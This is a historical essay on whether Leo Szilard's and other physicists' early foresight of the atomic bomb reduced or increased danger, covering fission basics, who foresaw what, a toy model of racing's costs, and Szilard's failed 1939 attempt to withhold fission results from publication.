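# Whether early foresight of nuclear weapons reduced or increased the danger

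## Fission, the bomb and the main events from 1933 to 1949

The first nuclear weapons got their explosive energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. Two German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States exploded the first bomb in July 1945. A few physicists saw the possibility well before any government did. One of them, the Hungarian Leo Szilard, left Berlin when Hitler took power and thought of a nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. After 1938 he and some colleagues tried to keep important results out of the journals and urged the American government to begin research. In 1945 they warned that the bomb would start an arms race.

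Szilard has a reputation as someone who predicted a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk. Katja Grace checked that story for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a rather mixed verdict. Another reading of the history is that alarmed people helped to bring about what they feared. Choosing between these readings requires some idea of what would have happened without Szilard and his colleagues, which in turn requires a little physics and a clear view of who knew what, and when.

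Seven other people matter throughout:

- Enrico Fermi, the leading neutron physicist, fled Fascist Italy for Columbia University in New York and later built the first reactor.
- Frédéric Joliot-Curie headed the Paris group that was first to publish evidence of neutrons from fission.
- Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, brought the news of fission to America and worked out which kind of uranium was responsible.
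- Albert Einstein, an old friend of Szilard's, signed the 1939 letter that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb.
- James Franck, a German émigré physicist in Chicago, gave his name to a report of June 1945 on the arms race to come.
- Vannevar Bush directed American uranium research before the Army took it over. The historian Alex Wellerstein, talking to Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, called him probably the most important single person in getting the bomb project started.
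- General Leslie Groves ran that project, the Manhattan Project, from September 1942.

### Fission and the number of neutrons

Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them, and in the 1930s physicists fired them at one element after another. Uranium, the heaviest element then known, gave off a confusing mixture of radioactivity. In 1934 Fermi's group took this as a sign of new elements heavier than uranium. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that one of the products was barium, an element from the middle of the periodic table.

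Their former colleague Lise Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, worked out the reason with her nephew Otto Frisch. A nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron can stretch it, and the electrical repulsion between the two ends then breaks it at the neck. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, give the energy released as about 200 million electron volts, compared with a few electron volts for the most energetic chemical reactions. Fermi had been splitting uranium since 1934 without knowing it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested this the same year, but according to Holden, in *A Brief History of the Delayed Discovery of Nuclear Fission*, nobody took the idea seriously, including Noddack herself. If someone had, every country would have had several more years of peacetime to think about bombs.

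A single fission still releases far too little energy to be useful. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that it must be scaled up by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Only a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one fission cause further fissions, can do this. If each fission sets off two more, about seventy doublings are enough.

Whether that can happen depends on a simple balance. A neutron loose in a mass of uranium may cause another fission, but it may also disappear into a uranium nucleus without splitting it, get absorbed by an impurity, or escape through the surface. Write *ν* for the average number of neutrons that a fission releases and *p* for the fraction of them that go on to cause another fission. The number of new fissions per fission is then

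*k* = *ν* × *p*.

When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. At exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a reactor, and above 1 it grows. Since *p* is always less than 1, a value of *ν* at or below 1 would have made a self-sustaining reaction, and therefore a bomb, impossible. The share of neutrons that must cause another fission to sustain the reaction is half if *ν* is 2 and less than a third if *ν* is 3.5.

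The key measurement in early 1939 was therefore the number of neutrons released per fission. It was difficult because experimenters had to distinguish a few new neutrons from the many they were using to provoke fission. Fermi's and Szilard's teams at Columbia each got about 2, and the Paris group got 3.5. The correct figure is about 2.5. The historian Spencer Weart notes in *Scientists with a secret* that a chain reaction looked only barely possible on the Columbia estimate, so the experiments removed the most reassuring reason for doubt but did not settle whether a chain reaction was possible.

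### Two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the element with the same chemistry but slightly different weights. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. Bohr argued in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235. Uranium-238 needs a fast neutron to split it, and it absorbs neutrons of certain intermediate energies without splitting. In a lump of natural uranium, uranium-238 absorbs most neutrons as collisions slow them down. Measurements on tiny separated samples confirmed Bohr's view early in 1940.

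One remedy is a moderator, a light material that slows the neutrons past the energies at which uranium tends to absorb them without splitting, before they hit uranium again. Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tried ordinary water in the spring of 1939 and found that its hydrogen absorbed too many neutrons. Very pure graphite works, and so does heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. With a good moderator, natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor, but it can't make a bomb. Slow neutrons take too long, and as Ord explains, the heat drives the uranium atoms apart before much of the material has reacted.

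The other remedy is to remove the uranium-238. The isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers had to separate them using their tiny difference in weight. They repeatedly pushed uranium gas through porous barriers or bent beams of uranium atoms with magnets. This was enormously expensive. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that housed the separation plants, accounted for about 60% of the money in Ord's breakdown of the Manhattan Project.

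The amount of separated uranium needed for a bomb depends on the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. A smaller lump has more surface relative to its volume, so too many neutrons escape. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published the theory in the autumn of 1939 without numbers, as the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* recounts. A few months later Frisch, now also in Birmingham, asked him what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235.

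Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, told the British government that the critical size was "about one pound". (The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942* reports the figure as about 5 kg, but the non-technical part of the memorandum twice gives it as a pound.) A later analysis, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), finds that the estimate was far too low but the reasoning was fundamentally sound. The low estimate made a bomb look easier to build than it was, since, as Frisch and Peierls conceded, a larger critical size would add to the technical difficulties.

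Plutonium offered a way around isotope separation. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns into element 94 in two steps of radioactive decay. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, suggested to Szilard that this element would probably split as readily as uranium-235. Chemists at Berkeley isolated it in early 1941, named it plutonium, and found that he was right. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, ordinary (if dangerous) chemistry can separate the two, so a reactor could now also produce material for bombs. But reactor plutonium tends to start reacting too early, so the designers had to crush it together with shaped explosives, which was much harder than firing one piece of uranium into another.

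### The main events

The American Institute of Physics and the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* supply many of the dates below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard, in London, thinks of a neutron chain reaction. |
| 1934 | Szilard applies for a secret patent. Fermi's group splits uranium without recognising it. |
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann find barium in irradiated uranium; Meitner and Frisch explain it as fission. |
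| 26 January 1939 | Bohr and Fermi announce fission at a conference in Washington. |
| March–April 1939 | Groups in New York and Paris detect and count the neutrons from fission. Szilard tries to hold back publication; the Paris group publishes. |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt receives Einstein's letter and sets up the Uranium Committee, a small advisory body under Lyman Briggs. |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls argue that a uranium-235 bomb is practicable. |
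| July 1941 | A British committee reaches the same conclusion in the MAUD report. |
| September 1942 | Groves takes charge of the Manhattan Project, which now has top wartime priority. |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team runs the first reactor at the Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) in Chicago. |
| 11 June 1945 | Franck, Szilard and five colleagues sign the Franck Report. |
| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests a plutonium bomb in New Mexico. |
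| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft drop a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. |
| 12 August 1945 | The United States publishes the Smyth Report, an official account of how it made the bomb. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb. |

### Who foresaw what

The statement that Szilard "foresaw the bomb" conflates a chain reaction, a usable weapon and an arms race, which different people foresaw at different times.

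People had speculated about atomic explosives for decades before 1933. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that needed a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a 1914 novel that Szilard had read. By 1933 most experts had become sceptical. Ernest Rutherford, the foremost nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the practical use of atomic energy as "moonshine" that September. Szilard contributed a mechanism the same month. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself. He did not know of any such element, and he was not thinking of fission. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau made much the same conditional remark in 1934.

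That year Szilard also applied for a British patent on the chain reaction, which the government kept secret at his request until 1949. Most of the patent concerned reactions that could not have worked. Wellerstein concludes on his blog, Restricted Data, that Szilard had not described a bomb, or really a reactor either. Badash and colleagues think Szilard wanted the patent to prevent publication, while Wellerstein thinks he wanted to interest the British authorities. MIRI reports that Grace found the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Wellerstein told Grace that its main use may have been to keep Szilard interested until fission was discovered.

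Szilard had been more than five years ahead of his colleagues, but his lead almost disappeared once they learned of fission. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at Berkeley, then all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Frisch, who had just explained fission, missed it. When a colleague in Copenhagen raised the idea, Frisch reasoned that the world's uranium deposits could not exist if a chain reaction were possible. But because several laboratories could work out the idea within a week, no one person could keep it secret.

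Many physicists talked about a bomb in the first weeks of 1939, and Szilard had warned the British government years earlier of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones, but none of them knew how to make one. Fermi, Bohr and the Paris group doubted that anybody would manage it for many years, if ever. Weart points out that they were right about the bomb as people then pictured it, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons. Szilard had been the first to think of the chain reaction, but Frisch and Peierls supplied the argument that made the weapon credible. They worked out that fast neutrons in a small piece of pure uranium-235 would be enough, and that a government could afford the separation plant, though it would be expensive. According to Ord, the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British explained it.

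People foresaw the arms race later still. Frisch and Peierls imagined two hostile countries with the bomb and recommended a British one as a counter-threat to Germany's, but they did not discuss the world after the war. Szilard, Bohr and Bush all came to worry about a nuclear arms race during the war, and Wellerstein, who otherwise tends to play Szilard down, thinks that on this point they "truly were visionary". Szilard's views took time to settle. In January 1944 he was still urging Bush to speed up the work, arguing that the public would not accept the sacrifices that peace required unless it had seen the bomb used. In March 1945 he wrote a long memorandum on how exposed the United States would be to atomic attack, and argued for international control, with a common authority or inspectorate overseeing atomic plants and materials everywhere. When he wrote it, the Army had been building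 the bomb for more than two years, and the first test was four months away. Roosevelt died before the memorandum could reach him.

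## What it means to say that foresight reduced the danger

A correct forecast changes the danger only if somebody acts on it, and the action may fail, backfire, or achieve only what others would have done anyway. For this reason, MIRI judges Szilard's predictions, such as his view that nuclear bombs could play a critical part in the conflict with Germany, more favorably than his actions. People can also change the danger without foreseeing much. Ord counts Briggs among the most influential individuals in the bomb's development because the Uranium Committee made so little progress under him. Briggs may well have delayed the American bomb, though he didn't do so out of worry about it.

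Ord concludes that the scientists saw the major issues clearly and had some notable successes, while "not obviously creating good effects overall". He doesn't claim that the effects were bad. The overall effect is difficult to judge because it includes the effects of the secrecy, the letter to Roosevelt, the race with Germany and the late attempts to prevent the bomb's use. Some of these acts made one disaster less likely and another more likely, so an overall judgment requires a list of the disasters and some way to weigh them against each other.

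### Five dangers

- A German monopoly. Germany alone has the bomb during the war and can use it, or threaten to, without fear of a reply in kind.
- Use of the bomb in the war, by any country.
- An earlier date for the first bomb.
- A faster arms race, in which rivals get the bomb sooner and everyone builds more of them.
- Nuclear war after 1945.

An earlier first bomb harms nobody by itself, but it adds years in which a nuclear war could happen, and the politics of the year it arrives may affect what governments do with it. A faster arms race likewise matters mostly because it could make war more likely or more destructive. Adding up all five as separate harms would therefore count some of the damage twice.

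The American project reduced some of these dangers and increased others. It lowered the chance of a German monopoly, since a Germany with the bomb would probably have faced an enemy that also had it. Yet Ord thinks the project probably raised the chance of a German bomb, because signs of American work slightly sped up the German programme. A German bomb would still have been less dangerous to Germany's enemies if they could retaliate with their own. The project also made the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki possible, and Soviet spies obtained a good deal of information from it.

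The effect of foresight on the risk of nuclear war after 1945 is much harder to judge. Belfield (2022) speculates in *Are you really in a race?* that if the first bomb had been delayed to the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, the prospects for international control might have been much better. Ruzza speculates in *Dawn of a Thousand Sun* that if nuclear weapons had come later, or never, the Cold War might have turned into open war.

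People even disagree about how the use of the bomb affected the arms race. Szilard argued in a 1960 interview that the American monopoly would have lasted longer if the United States had not used the bomb on Japan. Fewer disillusioned scientists would have left American weapons work, he said, and the Soviet Union would have had less reason to hurry. Ruzza replies that this argument is easy to reverse, because without a clear demonstration of the bomb, the Soviet Union might have invaded Japan or become more aggressive after the war.

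### Judging before and after the fact

Ord distinguishes between judging the scientists ex ante, based only on what they could know when they decided, and judging them ex post, based on everything that came out later as well.

Frisch and Einstein illustrate the difference. When people asked Frisch why he had not quietly dropped the idea of a uranium-235 bomb, he defended his choice ex ante, saying that there was a war on and that some German scientists had very probably thought of it too. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail. Both can be right, because Einstein's statement assumes knowledge that neither man had when he acted.

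Belfield accepts both kinds of judgment. He calls the scientists "arguably right, ex ante" to join a project meant to deter Hitler, but also says that they acted on a mistake whose main effect was to make nuclear weapons arrive sooner. One reader objected that this was partly hindsight bias, and that Belfield had not considered what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears had been correct. Belfield replied that the decisions of 1939 to 1942 were defensible, but that better information in 1942 or 1943 would have been useful, and that the work continued even after the information arrived. An ex ante judgment therefore has to specify which decision it covers and when, since a good reason to start in 1939 was not necessarily a good reason to continue in 1944.

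An act can also reduce the expected danger but turn out to have little effect. According to MIRI, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things could have gone. But they may have made little difference in practice, because the German project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

No nuclear war followed in the eight decades after 1945, but we don't know how likely one was. If the risk had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through those eighty years without a nuclear war would still have been about 45%. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but only weak evidence against a risk of 1%.

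### One person's share of the result

Even if we could establish that the Manhattan Project made the world safer or more dangerous, we would still not know how much of that effect to attribute to Szilard or Einstein.

The natural test is to remove the act and ask what else changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes the philosopher David Lewis describing a cause as "something that makes a difference". The test has a problem with overdetermination, where several causes are at work and each is sufficient for the result. Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* (2003) gives the example of two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same instant. Either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one throw still leaves the window broken, so by this test neither vandal broke it.

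Philosophers distinguish overdetermination from preemption, where one cause produces the result and another would have produced it otherwise. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and one holds his fire when he sees the other pull her trigger. The history of the bomb contains more backup causes than causes acting together, but in both cases the result would still have happened if one cause were removed. People often use "overdetermined" loosely for both.

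The discovery of fission is a good example. *A bomb without Einstein?* (Wellerstein, 2014) cites the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, who said shortly after the war that if the Germans had kept their discovery secret, the Americans would have made it within a few weeks. Lawrence's colleague Philip Abelson had been close to finding fission himself.

Some standbys could also replace more than others. Ruzza looks among the people who got Einstein's letter to Roosevelt for anyone whose failure would have stopped it. The banker Alexander Sachs delivered it, but Szilard and Einstein had also approached the aviator Charles Lindbergh, and they would probably have looked for someone else if Sachs had failed. So Sachs was replaceable, but this doesn't show that Szilard was, because he was the one looking for couriers. Wellerstein argues that even the letter may have been replaceable, because the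 decisive push for an American bomb came from Britain in 1941, by a route that did not depend on it. He concludes that one can't really credit or blame Einstein for the bomb in any direct way.

The less Szilard's letter hastened the bomb, the less credit or blame it deserves. If the bomb would have arrived at the same time without the letter, the letter neither protected the world from Hitler nor started the arms race. Szilard's admirers can't call it decisive against Hitler but incidental to the arms race, and his critics can't claim the reverse.

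Schaffer thinks that each vandal is a cause of the broken window and can be blamed for it. He points out that a judge would hardly accept the plea that the other rock would have broken the window anyway. That seems right about guilt. But asking whether foresight made the world safer is like asking whether the window would be intact if one vandal had stayed at home, which is a separate question from whether he deserves blame.

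The answer also depends on how much of the history we imagine away. Wellerstein removes one letter and finds that little changes. Belfield removes the advocacy and participation of many scientists, and argues that the United States would then not have made an all-out effort. Both claims can be true, because the effort may have needed many scientists even if it could have done without any one of them.

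Finally, a standby may arrive late. The first test came ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks after that. A delay of a few months would hardly have changed the long-run risk of nuclear war, but Japan might have surrendered before any bomb was ready. The same act could therefore matter much more for one danger than for another. Wellerstein warns that nobody can know how history would have gone if one variable had been different, which is a good reason to treat all such claims as rough probabilities.

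### A worked example with invented numbers

*G* is the harm of a German monopoly and *W* is the harm of a nuclear war after 1945, both measured on the same scale. The crudest scale is the number of deaths. All the probabilities below are invented.

Suppose that Germany has a 10% chance of a monopoly if nobody races it, and that racing cuts this to 1%. Racing then prevents an expected harm of 0.09*G*. Suppose also that racing brings the first bomb five years earlier, and that every year with nuclear weapons carries a 1% risk of nuclear war. The five extra years add an expected harm of about 0.05*W*. So racing pays only if

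0.09*G* > 0.05*W*,

which means that *G* must be more than about 0.56*W*. Racing could be the better choice even if a German monopoly would be only a little over half as bad as a nuclear war.

Now suppose that the chance of a German monopoly was only 2%, and that racing removes it completely. The condition becomes 0.02*G* > 0.05*W*, so a German monopoly would have to be more than two and a half times as bad as a nuclear war to justify the race. The result also depends heavily on how much earlier the bomb comes (see table).

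| Racing brings the bomb forward by | *G* must exceed, if racing cuts the German chance from 10% to 1% | *G* must exceed, if racing cuts it from 2% to 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.11*W* | 0.5*W* |
| 5 years | 0.56*W* | 2.5*W* |
| 10 years | 1.1*W* | 5*W* |

Einstein's regret in effect assumes that Germany had no chance of building the bomb. On that assumption, racing had a downside and no benefit, however terrible a German monopoly would have been. Frisch had to use an estimate of that chance that seemed reasonable in 1940. Whether racing reduces the danger depends so heavily on this estimate that information about the rival is extremely valuable, and Belfield's main advice is to make sure that a race exists before joining it.

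The same model can estimate the effect of one person's contribution. Suppose that the letter raised the chance of an American race by ten percentage points. Its expected net benefit is then a tenth of the benefit of racing, or 0.009*G* − 0.005*W*. Because other causes could have led to the race anyway, the letter mattered much less than the race itself. But whether the letter was good or bad still depends on whether racing was good or bad on balance, at least if the letter's only effect was to make the race more likely.

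The model leaves out a lot, most seriously any change in the yearly risk, which stays at 1% no matter who builds the bomb first or how the world learns of it. If racing raised the risk to 1.5% for ten years, it would do about as much harm as the five extra years. If it lowered the risk to 0.5% for ten years, say because the first country to have the bomb was a cautious one, it would roughly offset the harm of those five years. Nobody knows the yearly risk to within half a percentage point. The model also leaves out the large conventional war that Ruzza thinks nuclear weapons may have prevented.

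Counting the years in which nuclear war was possible also treats every nuclear war as equally bad. According to Ord, estimates put American production shortly after 1945 at fewer than twenty bombs a year. A war with those bombs would have been terrible, but far less destructive than one with the arsenals of the 1980s. If a later first bomb would have delayed the whole build-up by five years, racing added five years with large arsenals. If arsenals would have reached the same size by the same date anyway, the extra years were early ones, with few bombs.

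The model also leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The bombings count as a cost of racing unless they shortened the war enough to save more lives than they took. Ord considers it unclear whether the Soviet attack on Japan would have brought surrender on its own, or whether it would have come when it did without the bomb. The model also allows only one choice, to race or not, but a country can start a project and then stop when it learns that its rival has given up.

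Secrecy needs a different calculation, because withholding results could lower Germany's chance of a bomb without bringing the American one forward. In that case, secrecy has a benefit and no drawback in the model. But rivals who know little about each other may also become more afraid. Ord reports that American scientists began theoretical work on radioactive poisons in 1943 partly because they knew so little about the German programme that they feared Germany might use such poisons first.

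## Szilard's attempt to stop publication, 1939–1940

Szilard first proposed secrecy among physicists in 1935, almost four years before anyone had a result that needed to be kept secret. He told one professor that his ideas might cause an industrial revolution but could cause a disaster first, and that the physicists in the field would need to form something like a conspiracy. In a letter to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, he suggested that scientists show dangerous results only to nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

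The leading British physicists responded coolly to Szilard's warning in 1935. They thought his proposed chain reaction couldn't work, and they were right. Weart adds that they suspected him of wanting to make money from his patents and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Wellerstein told Grace that people at the time took Szilard for something of a crank, "perhaps accurately". Szilard complained to Lindemann that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late. Early warnings do have this problem, but it doesn't follow that his colleagues should have listened, because they had no evidence that set his warning apart from a mistaken one.

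### The argument with Fermi

When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot-Curie at once because they were the two people most likely to think of a chain reaction. But he caught a cold and spent a week or more in bed. By the time he recovered, Fermi had discussed the idea at a private meeting in Washington. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, to tell Fermi to keep it secret.

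Szilard describes what followed in his "Reminiscences" in *The Intellectual Migration*. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", so Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that someone could make a chain reaction. When Rabi asked how remote, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

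Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. They also disagreed about the odds, since Szilard considered it very likely that fission released neutrons. But Rabi's point holds even at Fermi's estimate of ten per cent. A person could accept that figure, reduce it further because a bomb needed more than a chain reaction, and still favour a few months of silence if silence did little harm. Fermi didn't think the harm would be small. According to Weart, he considered publication basic to scientific morality.

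### Letters to Paris

In late January a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram to the physicist George Placzek from Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot-Curie. It described Joliot-Curie's experiments as secret, and Szilard concluded that the Paris group was working on fission and wanted to hide it. Weart thinks Szilard misunderstood the telegram, because Joliot-Curie had not started on fission when Placzek left Paris, and scientists had always kept unfinished work from their rivals. But Szilard was right that the group was now studying fission. He wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February.

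Szilard later recalled telling Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. His letter, which survives in their correspondence, is much more tentative. Szilard wrote that he might have to send a cable in some weeks, and that the letter would help to explain it. He called the letter a precaution and hoped it would prove unnecessary. He said that some physicists in New York had discussed holding back papers but had reached no definite conclusions. He also explained how fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said that Fermi was in charge of the experiments at Columbia.

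Szilard raised the question of secrecy with Joliot-Curie, a competitor, but didn't ask him to do anything. Raising it meant explaining the chain reaction and telling him who else was looking for it. This probably did little harm, since Joliot-Curie had thought of the chain reaction himself.

Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later. He said he was trying to understand fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and asked for help for an Italian refugee. He did not mention secrecy. Anyone in Paris reading both letters would reasonably have concluded that Szilard spoke only for himself and that Fermi would publish. The promised cable did not come. Lew Kowarski, the third member of the Paris team, recalled that they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea and that they "simply published."

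Szilard meanwhile worked as hard on the measurement as on secrecy, because he needed to know whether the danger was real. He borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission in a single afternoon. Fermi also detected them, after borrowing Szilard's neutron source.

On 15 March German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. The next day the Columbia physicists sent their results to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, met Fermi in Washington and urged him to keep the work secret. Fermi disagreed but said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority. The Columbia groups then asked the journal to hold their papers.

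Before the three men left Washington, they learned that the French had announced the neutrons in the 18 March issue of *Nature*. Szilard had needed about six weeks to win Fermi over, and the French note came out just as he succeeded. Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which was the crucial figure. They left it to George Pegram, the head of the Columbia physics department, to decide whether to publish, and he took several weeks.

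### A pact that one laboratory could break

Szilard and his friends used those weeks to recruit. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a close friend of Halban's, signed a telegram to Halban that he and Szilard had drafted together. It contained a complete scheme:

- Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, so that there was a record of who had found what first.
- The journals would delay printing until it was certain that publication would do no harm.
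- Authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

The 1935 proposal had already included private sharing, but using journals to record priority was new. Members would lose little as researchers, because they could still read each other's work. A few editors could also handle most of the enforcement. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through the office of John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, and Szilard's group recruited him.

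Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, to ask whether *Nature* and the Royal Society's *Proceedings* would cooperate. Blackett and his colleague John Cockcroft promptly agreed to support the plan. Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anybody could keep really important results from military experts. He agreed anyway and drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing, though Weart says he apparently didn't post it immediately.

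The weakness of the scheme was that one laboratory could undo it. A single paper in *Nature* would inform the Germans about as well as ten. Suppose that a laboratory is deciding whether to join. Let *S* be the value it puts on keeping the secret, *p* the chance that the secret holds if it stays silent, and *C* the credit and money it expects to lose by waiting. Joining makes sense only if

*pS* > *C*.

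Recording priority at the journals lowered *C* but did not raise *p*, which falls quickly as the number of laboratories grows. If each laboratory has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, *p* is 90% for a laboratory that has to rely on one other, but about 35% for one that has to rely on ten. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, wrote to the theorist Paul Dirac to ask him to support Blackett. He warned Dirac that American scientists might suffer if they held back and others did not.

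Weart found that Columbia was the only place outside Paris where anyone was doing a similar experiment, though the French, like Fermi, believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. The pact was therefore much more likely to hold in March 1939 than the physicists in Paris had reason to think, although their own first note gave other laboratories a reason to start investigating.

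### Why the French refused

Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on 24 February about neutrons that Richard Roberts's group had seen at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Szilard replied that these were harmless. The fragments gave them off seconds after fission, and there were too few to sustain a chain reaction. Roberts's group had also promised to cooperate from then on. Szilard then asked whether the French would delay their papers too or thought everyone should publish everything. Joliot-Curie answered that he favored publishing now.

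The French sent *Nature* their estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission on 7 April, the date Weart gives for this last exchange, and the journal published it on 22 April.

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, says Joliot-Curie refused "apparently" because of a single letter in the *Physical Review*, submitted before all the Americans had joined. That roughly matches the first cable. But in the later recollections that Weart collected, the French team remembered several other reasons.

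Two of these concerned *C*, the cost of waiting. The French feared that others would overtake them if they held back. A journal's date of receipt should have protected their priority as long as everyone complied, but it could not prevent misreporting in the press. On 16 March Science Service had wrongly reported their discovery as a mere confirmation of Roberts's, and the French had very probably seen the report. They also needed money to develop nuclear power and thought it would be harder to get if they weren't the first to publish. I find this less convincing as a reason for publishing in *Nature*, since they could presumably have shown a manuscript to a French ministry in confidence.

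They also doubted that everyone would keep to such an unprecedented agreement, so *p* seemed small to them. This view was sensible given what they knew, but largely mistaken. As far as they could tell, the plan came from two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written. By April Szilard's side had much better evidence of support than it passed on. Weisskopf's telegram mentioned only an attempt to get the British journals to cooperate, and Szilard's final cable mentioned neither the British nor Bohr.

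Even if everyone complied, the French expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where they thought physicists surely already understood the importance of chain reactions. They were right that the idea was no longer secret, because newspapers were printing it, but the number of neutrons released per fission was less widely known. After the paper of 22 April, three German physicists wrote to their government in two separate letters, and G. P. Thomson decided to warn the British government. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to a week after the paper. Thomson and the three Germans presumably already knew that a chain reaction was conceivable, but according to Weart, the French result convinced many physicists that it was a real possibility.

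The remaining reason was that they, like Fermi and Bohr, doubted a bomb was near. They expected reactors much sooner. This made *S* small, and if *S* is close to zero, even a perfectly reliable pact isn't worth joining. This doubt was probably their most important reason. Joliot-Curie believed strongly in the international fellowship of science, and his team needed funding, but they still stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September.

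Joliot-Curie gave Szilard a shorter explanation in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he was certainly one of the first to understand Szilard's reasons, but that other people were working on the question, and scientific publications and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained what fission could mean for energy. He said these were his only reasons for refusing. He accepted the principle of an agreement, provided it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject. Taken literally, that condition would have included the German laboratories and defeated the purpose of the agreement. He didn't mention priority or money, though a scientist turning down a colleague's request might well leave those out. The team's fuller account comes from interviews and testimony in the 1960s. It is therefore hard to know how much weight each reason carried at the time.

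At Columbia, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, not knowing how much support Szilard's friends had found outside France. Szilard recalled that Pegram later gave him another reason. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, discovered that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the secret was already out. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet. Since the pact depended on members sharing results in private, anyone who didn't know the members could easily mistake sharing for a leak. The *Physical Review* printed the Columbia papers on 15 April, a week before the French published their number.

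### Whether more silence would have changed Joliot-Curie's mind

Szilard thought that Fermi and Pegram gave up on withholding publication too soon. He argued that if Columbia had persisted, Joliot-Curie "would have to come around", because Columbia would know his results without revealing its own.

Withholding Columbia's results could work only if Columbia had results that Paris lacked, and in the spring of 1939 it had very few. Both groups were measuring the number of neutrons released per fission, and Joliot-Curie's team got its figure without help. If Columbia had stayed silent, the French would also have received the credit for everything they published, which was one of the things they wanted. Fermi would have lost that credit to his rival because of a policy he had never believed in.

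Columbia tried withholding its papers for nearly three weeks. Weisskopf told the French so on 31 March, but they sent off their second paper anyway. Joliot-Curie might have given way after six months, but by then the number of neutrons released per fission, which Szilard most wanted to protect, would have been in print.

Szilard's threat of exclusion would have been stronger a year later. By then Fermi had measured how few neutrons graphite absorbs, and the French, who were committed to heavy water, could have learned something important from Columbia. But the threat was no longer needed, because the war had already stopped the French from publishing.

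An earlier and firmer request seems more promising to me. If Fermi had added a sentence about secrecy to his letter of 4 February, or if Szilard had been able to send his cable before the first French note, the French would have had a better reason to believe that Columbia would wait. Weart may be too generous in writing that the scheme came "within an inch of success", because the French also doubted the danger. Fermi doubted it too, so a letter from him might not have changed their minds.

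Szilard soon changed his approach. In July 1939 he told Joliot-Curie that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions, and that it might be possible to set up "a sort of second line of defense" later. The plan had merit because a bomb depended on a series of discoveries, so withholding later ones could still help after an earlier one had been published.

### The censorship of 1940

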